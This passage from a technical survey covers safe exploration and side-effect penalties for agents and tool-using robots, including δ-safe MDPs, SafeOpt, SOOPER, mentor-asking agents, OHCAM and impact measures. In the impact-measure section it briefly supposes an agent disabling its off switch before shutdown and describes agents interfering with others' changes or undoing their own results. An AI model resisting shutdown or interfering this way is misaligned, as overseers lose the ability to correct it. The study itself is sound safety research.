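The theorem gives no timescale, and developers of practical agents don't promise optimality in every computable environment. It matters for tools mainly as a warning about goals, because an agent told to find out everything a tool can do by trial alone will have to run the tool's most destructive command.

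### Staying where return is possible

An agent can avoid traps by going only to states from which it can probably return. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) formalized this idea in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. A Markov decision process is a state-transition model with probabilities and rewards, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in it. In their definition, the agent may be recalled at a random time while exploring. Its exploration policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy that would then bring it back to its home state with probability at least *δ*, taking the agent's uncertainty into account.

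The same return policy has to work across all the worlds the agent considers possible. Suppose an agent knows that one of two commands restores an archived folder and the other deletes it, but not which is which. Both possible worlds contain a command that restores the folder, but the agent can't rely on it because choosing between the commands would present the two-button problem again.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel replaced the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check efficiently. Their algorithm first finds the best policy for returning home and, for each state, a pessimistic estimate of the chance of getting home from there. It then looks for the policy that learns the most while keeping the estimated chance of return above δ. The agent updates its beliefs and repeats the calculation after every step. In one small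 test, the pessimism raised the estimated risk of a move from 20% to 40%, so the agent may refuse moves that meet the original condition.

In a larger test, a simulated rover explored a 2 km by 1 km area of real Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. It could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could enter craters it couldn't leave. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the map (the fall in entropy).

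| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious of the others learned more than twice as much. Among the cautious rovers, though, stricter safety limits reduced learning. The rover allowed a 30% risk of never getting home learned nearly five times as much as the one allowed 2%. When the rover had to be 100% certain of getting home, it couldn't explore at all.

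For software tools, the condition also rules out useful actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. Taken literally, it would rule out nearly everything, because most calls leave a log entry or change a timestamp that the agent can't restore. Somebody has to decide which parts of the state must be recoverable. If those parts include folders but not sharing links, an agent could archive a shared folder, move it back, and meet the condition even though the links are still broken.

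### Learning how to undo, and what can't be undone

Moldovan and Abbeel's agent uses a model to work out its way back. Leave No Trace, a 2018 method, learns the way back by practice. It trains two policies together, one that attempts the task and one that returns the system to its starting state. The second policy also learns to estimate how likely it is to succeed from each state. If the next action would lead to a state with a low estimate, the agent abandons the attempt and goes back. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) lists Leave No Trace among the more scalable approaches.

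These estimates come from experience, so they are least reliable early in training. If the reset policy fails, a person has to step in. The method therefore works best where mistakes are inconvenient but repairable, such as a robot knocking over an object. Under this method, an agent with `archive` would practise unarchiving test folders before touching real ones. This is sensible, but the agent would still have to delete something to learn that deletion is permanent.

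Another idea is to learn from the order of events. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes a 2021 method by Grinsztajn and colleagues that looks for states that always come before another state in recorded runs and never after it. The method infers that the agent can't get back to the first state from the second. In the logs of a shared drive, "the file exists" would come before "the file is permanently deleted" and never after it. The recordings can come from other people's work, so the agent doesn't need to delete anything itself.

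The inference can mistake a reversible action for a permanent one, or the reverse. If nobody in the logs ever unarchived a folder, archiving will look permanent even if a single command undoes it. That error is only inconvenient, but the opposite error is dangerous. For example, people may often delete a folder called "Drafts" and later create an empty one with the same name. An agent that sees only folder names would see "Drafts" disappear and come back, so deletion would look reversible. Plaut and colleagues note that the method has some theoretical grounding but no formal guarantee of how well an agent using it will perform.

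### Expanding a set of safe settings

When a tool has a numerical setting, an agent can start from a value known to be safe and move outwards in small steps. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that does this. It looks for the setting with the best result while keeping the result of every setting it tests above a safety threshold. Researchers have used it and its variants to tune robot controllers and deep brain stimulation.

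SafeOpt needs a safe starting set and a *Lipschitz constant* *L*, an upper limit on how quickly the safety measure can change as the setting changes. From its measurements, the algorithm calculates a cautious lower estimate ℓ(*x*) for each setting *x*. A new setting *x*′ counts as safe if

ℓ(*x*) − *L* × (distance from *x* to *x*′) ≥ threshold.

Suppose an agent is choosing how many requests per second to send to a server, and at least 20% of the server's capacity must stay free. At 100 requests, the cautious estimate is that 50% is free, which is 30 percentage points above the limit. If each extra request uses at most half a point, the agent can safely go up to 160. It might then test 160, find that at least 40% is still free, and extend the safe range to 200. At each step, SafeOpt considers the safe settings that might be the best or might reveal more safe settings, and tests the one it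 is most uncertain about.

If its assumptions hold, the algorithm will, with high probability, never test an unsafe setting. They fail if the server shuts down entirely above 180 requests, because the change at that point exceeds the assumed limit of half a point per request. The agent will then cause an outage while following the rule correctly. Sudden changes like this are common in software. For example, when storage is nearly full, one extra file can make `archive` delete folders instead of moving them. No finite Lipschitz constant can describe a jump on a continuous scale. On a scale that moves in steps, a constant large enough to allow for the jump could stop the agent from exploring at all.

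Even for smooth systems, the constants that safety guarantees depend on are hard to determine. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that the Lipschitz constant is critical to safety but typically unknown. SafeOpt's usual error estimates also need an upper bound on the unknown function's complexity, which is hard to obtain in practice. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, to their knowledge, every implementation had used rules of thumb instead, which voids the guarantee. They proposed a version that stays safe without the complexity bound but still needs a valid Lipschitz constant.

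SafeOpt can also miss the best setting. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) notes that the safe set may never grow to include it. If the best setting lies on the far side of an unsafe range, a cautious agent will never reach it. SafeOpt's designers accept this limitation, and *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines the goal as the best result within the largest safe set reachable from the starting point.

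Later versions cover more realistic problems. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) handles several safety measures at once. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) requires the agent to be able to return as well as stay safe, and tests this on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The algorithm explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version without the return requirement soon got stuck, and a rover that moved at random attempted an unsafe action. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) extends the approach to moving systems, and proves that the agent will eventually explore, to within a set tolerance, everything it can safely reach and return from.

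### Keeping the expected cost within a budget

In a *constrained Markov decision process*, each action has a cost as well as a reward. The agent maximises its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost at or below a budget *d*. The cost can represent many kinds of harm as one number, but the budget limits only the average across runs. With a budget of 1, a policy that causes harm with a cost of 100 in one run out of 100, and none in the others, is within the limit, even if that harm is irreversible.

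The agent also has to stay within the budget while it is still learning how much harm its actions cause. Wendl and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SOOPER, which starts with a cautious backup policy. Before each action, SOOPER adds up the harm so far in the current run, the expected harm from taking the action and then following the backup policy, and an allowance for what the agent doesn't know. If the total reaches the budget, the backup policy takes over.

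Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 4. It estimates that the next action, followed by the backup policy, will use 5 more, and it adds an allowance of 2 for uncertainty. The total is 11, so it doesn't take the action. After more data from other runs, the allowance might fall to 0.5, which brings the total to 9.5 and lets the agent take the action. SOOPER also practises in a learned simulation, where mistakes cause no real harm, and gives itself a bonus for exploring what it understands least.

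Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within the budget in every training run. The proof requires a backup policy that is safe in the real environment, known limits on how abruptly the environment and the costs can change, and a model whose uncertainty estimates are accurate. In simulation, they first trained backup policies under slightly wrong physics, then ran SOOPER under the correct physics. It stayed within budget throughout training in all tasks. They also trained a real remote-controlled car to drive around three tyres, starting from a policy built in a simulator. Across five repetitions, the car roughly doubled its reward, and the measured cost never exceeded the budget.

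That result means zero constraint violations, but there may still have been collisions, since a budget above zero can allow some. Someone also reset the car between runs. Wendl and colleagues list learning from one continuous run, without resets, as an open problem. An agent working on a company's live data usually has to learn this way.

Without a backup policy, the agent has to find a safe policy itself, and it may cause harm while looking. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose full title includes the phrase "zero constraint violation", has a theorem for this case. During a first estimation phase, the learner may break the constraint by a limited amount in each run. With high probability, every policy it uses after that is safe. The theorem's limit on the length of the first phase grows with the square of the number of states. A tool that depends on 20 yes/no facts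 has about 1.05 million states, and the square of that is about 1.1 trillion. The phase could be far shorter in practice, but even one violation may be too many if the harm is irreversible.

### Asking a mentor

An agent facing the two buttons could ask someone who knows which one erases the database, and so learn the answer without pressing either. The theoretical difficulty is deciding when to ask, because an agent that needs approval for every action saves its mentor little work.

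Mentee, an agent that Cohen and colleagues designed in response to their own theorem, lets a mentor do all its exploring. It hands over control with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from watching. This probability falls to zero because there is only a finite amount to learn, and the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 by 10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap with a permanent penalty. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than the mentor and better than three agents, including Inq, that explored for themselves until they fell into traps. Mentee handed over control on 6.7% of steps.

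Mentee is safe in this sense only when it explores. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could still destroy itself when acting alone if it generalises badly from what it has seen. In the test, its mentor also knew every trap, and few users of an unfamiliar tool could know that much.

A mentor isn't enough if the agent can't recognise when it needs help. The 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues proves that, in the worst case, any agent either keeps asking for help at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. To do better, the agent needs the mentor's behaviour to be simple enough to learn, and it needs a condition called *local generalization*. Under this condition, if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one, and the difference in risk is at most a constant times the distance between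 the two situations.

Under these conditions, the agent can proceed as follows:

1. It keeps a list of situations in which it asked for help, with the action the mentor chose in each.
2. In a new situation, a standard learning algorithm proposes an action.
3. The agent finds the most similar situation on its list in which the mentor chose that same action.
4. If even that one is too different, the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do. Otherwise it takes the proposed action, and still asks occasionally to improve its predictions.

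As the number of steps grows, the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help and the total extra risk compared with the mentor both go to zero. That paper dealt only with avoiding catastrophe. In a 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that the same algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in environments with irreversible actions, infinitely many states and no resets. They believe this is the first such result.

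This work is a long way from practical use, as the researchers say. Over *T* steps, the limit on the number of questions grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the limit for a million steps is about 32,000 questions with one dimension and about 534,000 with ten, or more than one question for every two steps. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and can measure similarity perfectly.

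The method would fail with `archive` if the agent measured similarity poorly. Suppose the mentor has approved archiving several old folders, none of them shared. If the agent compares folders only by age and size, it will treat an old shared folder as familiar and archive it without asking. The agent may also repeat the mentor's mistakes, because a user who doesn't know that `archive` breaks links will tell it to go ahead.

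### Harm the agent has no signal for

A guarantee about costs covers only the costs that someone has defined and the agent can observe. Suppose a designer defines the cost of a call as the number of files it deletes and sets the budget to zero. The agent then archives a shared folder while storage has room. The call deletes no files, so the agent stays within its budget even though forty colleagues lose access to the folder.

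More data wouldn't correct this. If the agent never looks at links, it gets the same responses, rewards and costs from the real `archive` as from a version that leaves links alone, so any learning rule will behave the same way with both. A proof that the agent stays within budget is equally valid for both versions, but only the real one does harm, so the proof can't imply anything about that harm. This is true even if the agent never comes close to using up its budget.

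Adding the links to the cost function solves the problem for links, but only because someone already knew about them. SOOPER can learn costs from experience, but only if something reports each cost when it occurs. The 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues lists observed costs among the assumptions behind two earlier guarantees for constrained problems, along with resets and a policy known in advance to be safe. SafeOpt has the same limitation because it protects only the quantities it measures.

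Delayed harm can go unnoticed even when it has a defined cost. Suppose each training run lasts a day and then someone resets the environment. The reset cancels the deletion that `archive` had scheduled for day 30, so the agent never incurs that cost. It could complete a thousand runs within its cost limit and then, in real use, cause every folder it archives to be deleted a month later. To prevent this, the designer would have to count the cost when the agent schedules the deletion, which again requires knowing that `archive` schedules one.

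Asking for help is a partial exception. In Plaut and colleagues' model, the agent never observes how risky its actions are and learns only from what the mentor does. The model's guarantee therefore holds for every kind of harm that meets the local generalization condition, including kinds nobody wrote down. If the mentor never archives shared folders, the agent can learn to avoid archiving them too, without knowing that links exist. But the agent must be able to tell shared folders from unshared ones, and the mentor must have some reason to avoid the harm, or at least a habit of avoiding it.

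Other approaches are meant to work without a list of harms. Impact measures penalise change in general, and sandboxes let the agent experiment where its mistakes do no real harm. An impact measure still has to detect the change, though, and a sandbox can reveal only the effects it reproduces.

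## Robots that learn what objects and tools do

Robot experiments on tools usually build on the affordance, an idea from psychology. In *The Theory of Affordances* (1979), James Gibson defined affordances as what the environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". He made up the noun to cover both the animal and its surroundings in one word. For example, a five-inch cube affords grasping to a human hand, but a ten-inch cube does not.

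An affordance, unlike a side effect, doesn't depend on what anyone wants. A knife affords both cutting and being cut, whichever its user intends. Gibson thought that people can see most basic affordances directly, without much learning, but he also listed hidden dangers, such as quicksand that looks like sand and acid that looks like water. He described an experiment in which crawling babies came to the edge of a drop covered by sturdy glass. Many of them patted the glass and could feel that it was solid, but they still went by what they saw and wouldn't crawl onto it.

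Roboticists made affordances learnable by treating them as a relation between an action, an object and an effect. Montesano, Lopes and colleagues (2007), in *Modeling Affordances using Bayesian networks*, point out that a robot can use this relation to predict an effect from the object and the action, to choose an action for a given object and goal, or to choose an object, such as a tool, for a given action and goal.

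*What Can I Do Here?* (Khetarpal et al., 2020) formally defines affordances for reinforcement learning. Each action has an *intent*, the result it is meant to have in each state. A state affords an action if the actual result would be within a set distance of the intent. An agent that considers only afforded actions can plan faster because it has fewer options to compare. The definition accounts for a side effect only if the description of the state includes what changed. If that description contains only the positions of blocks, an action that moves a block as intended but also chips a cup still counts as afforded.

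### Random trials with a few fixed movements

In the classic design, a robot has a small set of built-in movements. It applies them at random to a tool or an object and records measurements before and after each movement. Later it picks the movement whose recorded result best fits its goal. It can also predict results for a new tool or object if it has learned how results depend on visible features such as shape and size.

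In *Behavior-Grounded Representation of Tool Affordances*, Stoytchev (2005) gave a robot arm five tools (a plain stick and four with L-shaped or T-shaped ends) and a hockey puck to move with them. The arm could extend, contract, or slide left or right, by two or five inches. For up to an hour per tool, the robot chose movements at random while an overhead camera tracked the puck. Whenever the puck moved more than half an inch, the robot stored its own movement and the puck's position before and after.

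The robot then had to move the puck to each of four goals, from each of four starting positions, with each tool. It succeeded in 69 of 80 tests (86%), and all 11 failures involved the nearest or farthest goal. The plain stick never brought the puck back to the nearest goal, because that requires turning the wrist before pulling, which was not among the robot's movements. More trials with the same movements would not have revealed this use of the stick.

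The most common failure was pushing the puck out of the tool's reach, which the robot could not undo. During the learning hour, a person put the puck back whenever this happened. The robot had stored where each push left the puck, but it never checked whether a push would leave the puck within reach. It chose each movement based only on the direction of the push, its past success and how far the tool would have to move first.

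Stoytchev also simulated a broken tool. The robot practised with the T-shaped hook and then had to use an L-shaped one of the same colour, which it treated as the same tool because it recognised tools by colour alone. It still solved all 16 tests. When a movement relied on the missing part of the hook, the puck did not move as expected, and the robot lowered its estimate of that movement's success rate. Each record started at one success in one use, and the robot ignored records with a rate of 50% or less, so a single failure ruled out a new record. This is a good way to correct a model when a failed push does no harm. However, because the robot recognised tools only by colour, it could not predict anything about a new tool and had to explore each one from scratch.

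Montesano and colleagues linked the effects of a robot's actions to the visible features of objects. In 250 trials, their humanoid robot Baltazar grasped, tapped or touched balls and boxes of three sizes and several colours. A person chose the object, the robot chose the action at random, and nobody told it whether the action had succeeded. From its measurements, the robot learned a *Bayesian network*, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which others, with probabilities attached. Choosing actions at random helps to separate cause from coincidence. If the robot had tapped only balls, it couldn't have determined whether the tapping or the shape caused the movement.

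The network correctly learned that colour was irrelevant and that small balls roll faster than large ones after a tap. Montesano and colleagues then left out one trial at a time and used the network to infer which action the robot had performed from the object and the effects. It was right 98% of the time. Without data from the robot's contact sensor, accuracy levelled off at 85% even with more trials. Touching a box and tapping it then looked the same, because boxes don't roll and the hand ended up in almost the same place.

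In one trial, a ball fell off the table. The network had variables for speed, distance and contact but none for falling, so the fall could appear only as unusual readings of those three.

Recent systems focus on tools the robot has never held. *GROW²* (2026) predicts which object in a scene would serve as a tool and which part of it to use, and compares these predictions with human annotations for ten types of task. *A²-VLA* (2026) predicts which part of a new tool is useful and revises that prediction through trials in simulation, and then a real robot uses the tool for jobs such as cutting sand or lifting a ring. These tests score the choice of part or the success of the task, so a tool that did the job but scratched the table would score as well as one that left no mark.

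### Testing where hypotheses disagree

Random trials often repeat what a robot could already predict. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) introduced OHCAM, a method that chooses its experiments. The paper's main example is a robot that wipes a stained plate with a sponge. Wiping makes the plate worse if the sponge is dirty, and it knocks off any soda can standing on the plate.

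The dirty sponge causes a conditional effect. The falling can is also a *quantified effect*, which involves objects not named in the command. The command is "wipe this plate with this sponge", but the effect applies to any can on the plate.

OHCAM knows at the start which actions exist and which facts describe the state, but not what the actions require or change. For each fact that an action might change, it begins with three simple hypotheses: the action never changes the fact, always makes it true, or always makes it false. It scores each hypothesis *h* with the formula

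*L*(*h*) = |*C*| log *α* + (FP + FN) log *ε*

Here |*C*| is the number of conditions in the hypothesis, FP is the number of false positives (predicted changes that didn't happen), and FN is the number of false negatives (changes that happened but weren't predicted). Both *α* and *ε* lie between 0 and 1, so their logarithms are negative, and each condition or error lowers the score. In the robot tests both were 0.1, so each condition or error lowers the score by one point if the logarithms are base 10.

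Suppose the robot has wiped 20 plates, five of them with a wet sponge, and only those five ended up with water on them.

| Hypothesis | Conditions | Errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping never leaves water | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Wiping always leaves water | 0 | 15 | −15 |
| Wiping leaves water if the sponge is wet | 1 | 0 | −1 |

OHCAM adds conditions to its model only when simpler explanations fail, and it can find the third hypothesis without listing every possible combination of conditions. Adding a condition makes a hypothesis predict the change in fewer situations, which can remove false positives but never false negatives. A refinement of "always leaves water" can therefore score at most −1, the penalty for one condition with no errors left. That beats −5, so the hypothesis is worth refining. Once the third hypothesis scores −1, no hypothesis with two conditions can beat it, and the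 search can stop.

This saves a lot of computation. The planning domain Nurikabe, a tile puzzle, includes an effect with three conditions. Conditional-SAM, the cautious learner by Mordoch and colleagues, generated 637,000 hypotheses for it when allowed three conditions per effect. OHCAM generated fewer hypotheses than Conditional-SAM did even when Conditional-SAM was limited to one condition per effect.

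The preference for simple explanations makes rare effects harder to learn. If only one of the 20 wipes had used a wet sponge, "never leaves water" would have one error and no conditions, while the true hypothesis would have one condition and no errors, so both would score −1. OHCAM subtracts a further penalty when an effect involves an object outside the command, so with these settings a single fall is not enough for the correct explanation of the falling can to outscore "wiping never moves cans". This tolerance lets the robot ignore camera errors, but the robot may have to cause an unusual kind of harm several times before its model includes it. In tests without noise, Jewett and colleagues made *ε* so small that one wrong prediction practically eliminated a hypothesis.

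To choose its next action, OHCAM looks for disagreement. The hypotheses vote on what will happen, with more weight for those that fit the data better, and OHCAM computes the *entropy* of the vote:

*Z* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of the weight behind each predicted result. Suppose four equally weighted hypotheses concern picking up a block. One predicts that only this block will move, two predict that the block beneath it will move too, and one predicts that the action will fail. The shares are 25%, 50% and 25%, so the entropy is 1.5 bits. If all four agreed, the entropy would be zero and the robot would learn nothing from the test. After both blocks move, the two hypotheses that predicted this gain weight. The one that predicted a single moving block loses weight but stays in the running in case the camera was wrong, and OHCAM replaces the one that predicted failure with a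 more complex hypothesis.

An informative test may need preparation, such as putting a can on a plate before wiping it. OHCAM therefore spends at most five seconds simulating up to 1,000 sequences of four actions, and adds up the expected information from each sequence. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, updates its hypotheses and plans again.

This way of choosing tests has two gaps. First, OHCAM creates a hypothesis about objects outside the command only after such an object has changed. Before the first can falls, it has no competing hypotheses about cans to test, so the robot has to discover the effect by luck or while testing something else. Second, the entropy measures only information, not harm. If half the weight is behind "this will break the plate" and half behind "this won't", the action ranks especially high as a test. A designer could combine OHCAM with one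 of the limits from research on safe exploration, but Jewett and colleagues relied on a human supervisor.

### Results in simulation and on a robot arm

Jewett and colleagues tested OHCAM on the six planning domains that Mordoch and colleagues had used. In each domain, OHCAM learned from 100 actions it chose itself, while Conditional-SAM learned from 100 actions by an expert planner that had the true model and acted at random 20% of the time. The learners then had to solve ten harder problems per domain, and the results are averages over five runs.

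| Domain | What the agent manages | OHCAM | Conditional-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Satellites that turn and take images | 96% | 100% |
| Maintenance | Aircraft repairs | 100% | 98% |
| Briefcase | A briefcase whose contents move with it | 100% | 60% |
| Miconic | A lift that passengers board and leave | 100% | 82% |
| CityCar | Roads with cars on them | 70% | 10% |
| Nurikabe | A tile puzzle | 96% | 0% |

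Conditional-SAM did worse mainly because it permits only what the data proves safe, and 100 actions are too few to prove much in a large domain. OHCAM acts on its best guess, so it needs less data but has no safety guarantee. OHCAM also learned much more from experiments it chose itself than from random actions, and after 100 actions it did about as well as it did with the expert's data. Other learning methods also solved more problems with OHCAM's data than with random data.

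CityCar was the hardest domain for OHCAM, largely because one effect occurs only when the agent destroys a road with a car on it, which rarely happens in random play. OHCAM's models predicted 99.5% of the changes in a separate set of CityCar test actions but solved only 70% of the problems. A model with high average accuracy can therefore still miss a rare effect that a plan depends on.

An agent can also complete its tasks with an inaccurate model. A rival method, Cluster&Intersect, solved every Miconic problem even though it underestimated how many passengers would board. The error did no harm because the lift could return to the same floor without penalty. Success at tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent knows a tool's side effects, unless those effects interfere with the task.

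For the physical tests, Jewett and colleagues used a Kinova Gen3 robot arm and a camera at the side of the table. The arm performed 250 actions in each of two setups, which took 45 to 75 minutes. In the first, some blocks were magnetic, so picking up one could also lift the one below it. In the second, the robot wiped a plate. This time the problem was a wet sponge instead of a dirty one, and it left water behind. If there was a can on the plate, wiping knocked it onto the table.

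OHCAM's final model included both effects of wiping: a wet sponge leaves a spill on whatever the robot wipes, and a can on the plate ends up on the table. The robot could therefore move the can away and pick the right sponge before wiping. OHCAM's models solved all ten block tasks, seven of which required knowledge of conditional effects, and all five plate tasks, four of which required it.

Jewett and colleagues report that a model without conditional effects solved 20% of the block tasks and 40% of the plate tasks. The plate figure is hard to reconcile with their own count, because it means the model solved two of the five tasks when only one was supposed to be solvable without conditional effects. There were also only fifteen tasks in total. Because the team reran any plan that failed due to a camera or gripping error, the results reflect the quality of the learned model more than the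 reliability of the whole robot.

Both rival methods did badly on the real data, about 5% of which was faulty. In the block setup, neither produced a model that could be used to plan any of the tasks. A single wrong observation can make Conditional-SAM discard the true explanation. The magnets also created an effect with alternative triggers, which Mordoch and colleagues had left to future work. The blocks separate if either the upper or the lower one is not magnetic. Jewett and colleagues added a step that combines hypotheses until together they explain every observed case. They describe this step as sufficient for simple alternatives.

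Some of the magnet effects were irreversible, and some could have damaged the arm. If the robot put down a block with another one stuck beneath it, its joints could come under excessive force. A person therefore supervised every session.

### What the camera and the vocabulary leave out

The wet sponge and the falling can suit experiments because their effects are visible, finish within seconds and stay on the table. Trials can clearly teach a robot about such effects, including some that nobody requested. The robot also starts with a lot of help, because people give OHCAM the vocabulary it uses to describe the world, which included "wet", "spill", "can" and "on" for the plate tasks.

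Without the word "wet", the learner could not tell a wet sponge from a dry one, and water would seem to appear at random. If the vocabulary had no word for spills or water, wiping with the wet sponge would seem to have no side effect. Whoever wrote the vocabulary already had some idea of what might go wrong. Likewise, Baltazar could learn about contact only because someone had fitted a contact sensor.

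Breakage shows the problem most clearly. The Kinova system decided whether one object was on another by comparing their sizes and the positions of their centres. A cracked plate has the same centre as an intact one, so the robot would have recorded no change. In Stoytchev's test with the broken tool, the experimenter swapped in the damaged tool between sessions. The robot learned to work around the missing part, but it had no chance to learn which of its own movements might snap a hook.

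OHCAM also assumes that the affected object is related to an object in the command, either directly or through a chain of other objects. The can meets this condition because it is on the plate. When an object not named in the command changes, OHCAM searches for the shortest such chains and builds its hypotheses from them, so it doesn't have to consider every object in the room. Suppose a robot presses a wall switch and a freezer in the next room turns off. If the vocabulary has no relation such as "is wired to", there may be no chain between the switch and the freezer, in which case OHCAM can't form the right hypothesis even if the robot detects that the freezer has stopped.

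In practice it would probably not see this, because the freezer is out of view. OHCAM treats its description of the state as complete apart from occasional errors, and Jewett and colleagues leave settings with hidden facts to future work. If a can rolled behind a box, a system that compares only what the camera can see would give the robot no reason to go and look.

Timing limits these experiments in the same way. The robots compared the situation just before and just after a movement, so if water from the sponge seeped under the plate and warped a wooden table overnight, no trial would include the damage.

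## Impact measures: penalising side effects in simulated worlds

By the end of its trials, the Kinova robot could predict that wiping a plate would knock the can off it. The robot has no reason to act on that prediction unless its goal counts a fallen can as bad. A designer could subtract points for fallen cans, but would then have to think of spilled water, scratched tables and everything else the robot might disturb. An impact measure replaces this list with a penalty for change in general. At each step the agent receives

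*r* − *β* × *d*(*s*; *s*′)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state after the agent's action, and *s*′ is a *baseline* state to compare it with. The *deviation measure* *d* is the size of the difference between the two states, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty for it.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) argues for penalising side effects rather than banning irreversible actions. A ban would stop an agent from making an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. With a penalty, the agent still breaks the eggs because the omelette is worth more than the penalty, but it walks around a vase because breaking it would save only a little time.

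They describe three baselines:

- The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

### Relative reachability

The simplest deviation measure is *unreachability*, or how hard it would be for the agent to get from its current state to the baseline. *Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, looks at every state the agent might want to reach:

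*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

The sum runs over all states *x*, and |*S*| is the number of states. *R*(*s*; *x*) is the reachability of *x* from *s*. In the undiscounted version, this is the agent's highest possible probability of ever reaching *x* from *s*. In the discounted version, each step multiplies it by a factor slightly below 1, so distant states count as harder to reach. Because of the "max", only losses of reachability count.

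Suppose a drive holds one file and has a display setting, "list" or "grid", that the agent can switch freely. The file either exists or doesn't, so there are four states. While the file exists, the agent can reach all four, because it can delete the file. After deleting it, the agent can reach only two.

| State *x* | Reachable if the agent does nothing | Reachable after deleting the file | Loss |
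|---|---|---|---|
| File exists, list | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| File exists, grid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No file, list | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No file, grid | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average loss is 0.5, which is the undiscounted penalty for deleting the file. If *β* is 10, the agent loses five points for the deletion, so it will delete the file only if that gains it more than five. Switching the display has no penalty because the agent can switch it back.

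### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed a broader measure in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Attainable utility preservation (AUP) looks at how well the agent could still pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of *auxiliary* reward functions, each of which stands for one such goal. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the formulas:

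Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

Scale(*s*) = Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

AUP reward = *r*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the best total score the agent could get on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued only that goal, with later scores counting slightly less. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, both sums run over the auxiliary goals, and *λ* has the same role as *β*. Dividing by the scale makes the penalty independent of the units of the scores.

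Suppose the auxiliary goals in the file example are "the file exists" and "the display is a grid", and the agent could score 1 on each if it did nothing now. Deleting the file lowers the first score to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The penalty is 1 and the scale is 2, so the ratio is 0.5. With Turner's default *λ* of 0.67, the deletion reduces the agent's reward by about a third of a point.

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designer wants, and Turner generated them at random. He reasons that an action which ruins many arbitrary goals will probably ruin the intended one too.

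AUP also penalises gains in ability. An agent that disabled its off switch just before being shut down would be able to achieve more than if it did nothing, so a measure that counts only losses would not discourage it. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can get in the way of changes people want.

### How a poor choice backfires

If the baseline is the starting state, an impact measure also penalises an agent for changes that other people make, so the agent has a reason to prevent them. On a shared drive, it might stop a colleague from deleting an old draft. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference* and tested it in a gridworld, a simple simulated world made of squares. A conveyor belt carried a sushi dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish. Under both relative reachability and the attainable-utility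 measure, the agent took the sushi off the belt when the baseline was the starting state, but not when it was inaction or stepwise inaction.

The inaction baseline has a different fault, *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes its own good result. In another gridworld, the agent received a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so it counted as a deviation for as long as it stayed intact. With discounted relative reachability, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Stepwise inaction avoids this because it penalises the agent only once for each action.

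Unreachability fails with all three baselines because it doesn't measure the size of a loss. With the starting state as the baseline, an agent that irreversibly deletes one file incurs the maximum penalty of 1, because it can't return to that state. Deleting 99 more files adds no further penalty. In the gridworld test, a box blocked the agent's way. Pushing it right left it movable, while pushing it down wedged it permanently in a corner. The agent couldn't restore the exact starting position after either push, so both incurred the full penalty, and it took the shorter route, which wedged the box. Agents using relative reachability or the attainable-utility measure avoided the corner, since a wedged box rules out more future states.

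Krakovna and colleagues trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and tried eight values of *β*. They kept the value with the best hidden score, which included a penalty for the side effect being tested. The experiments therefore show that a good value of *β* existed in these worlds, but a designer who didn't know about the side effect would have had no such score to find it with.

### Delayed effects and future tasks

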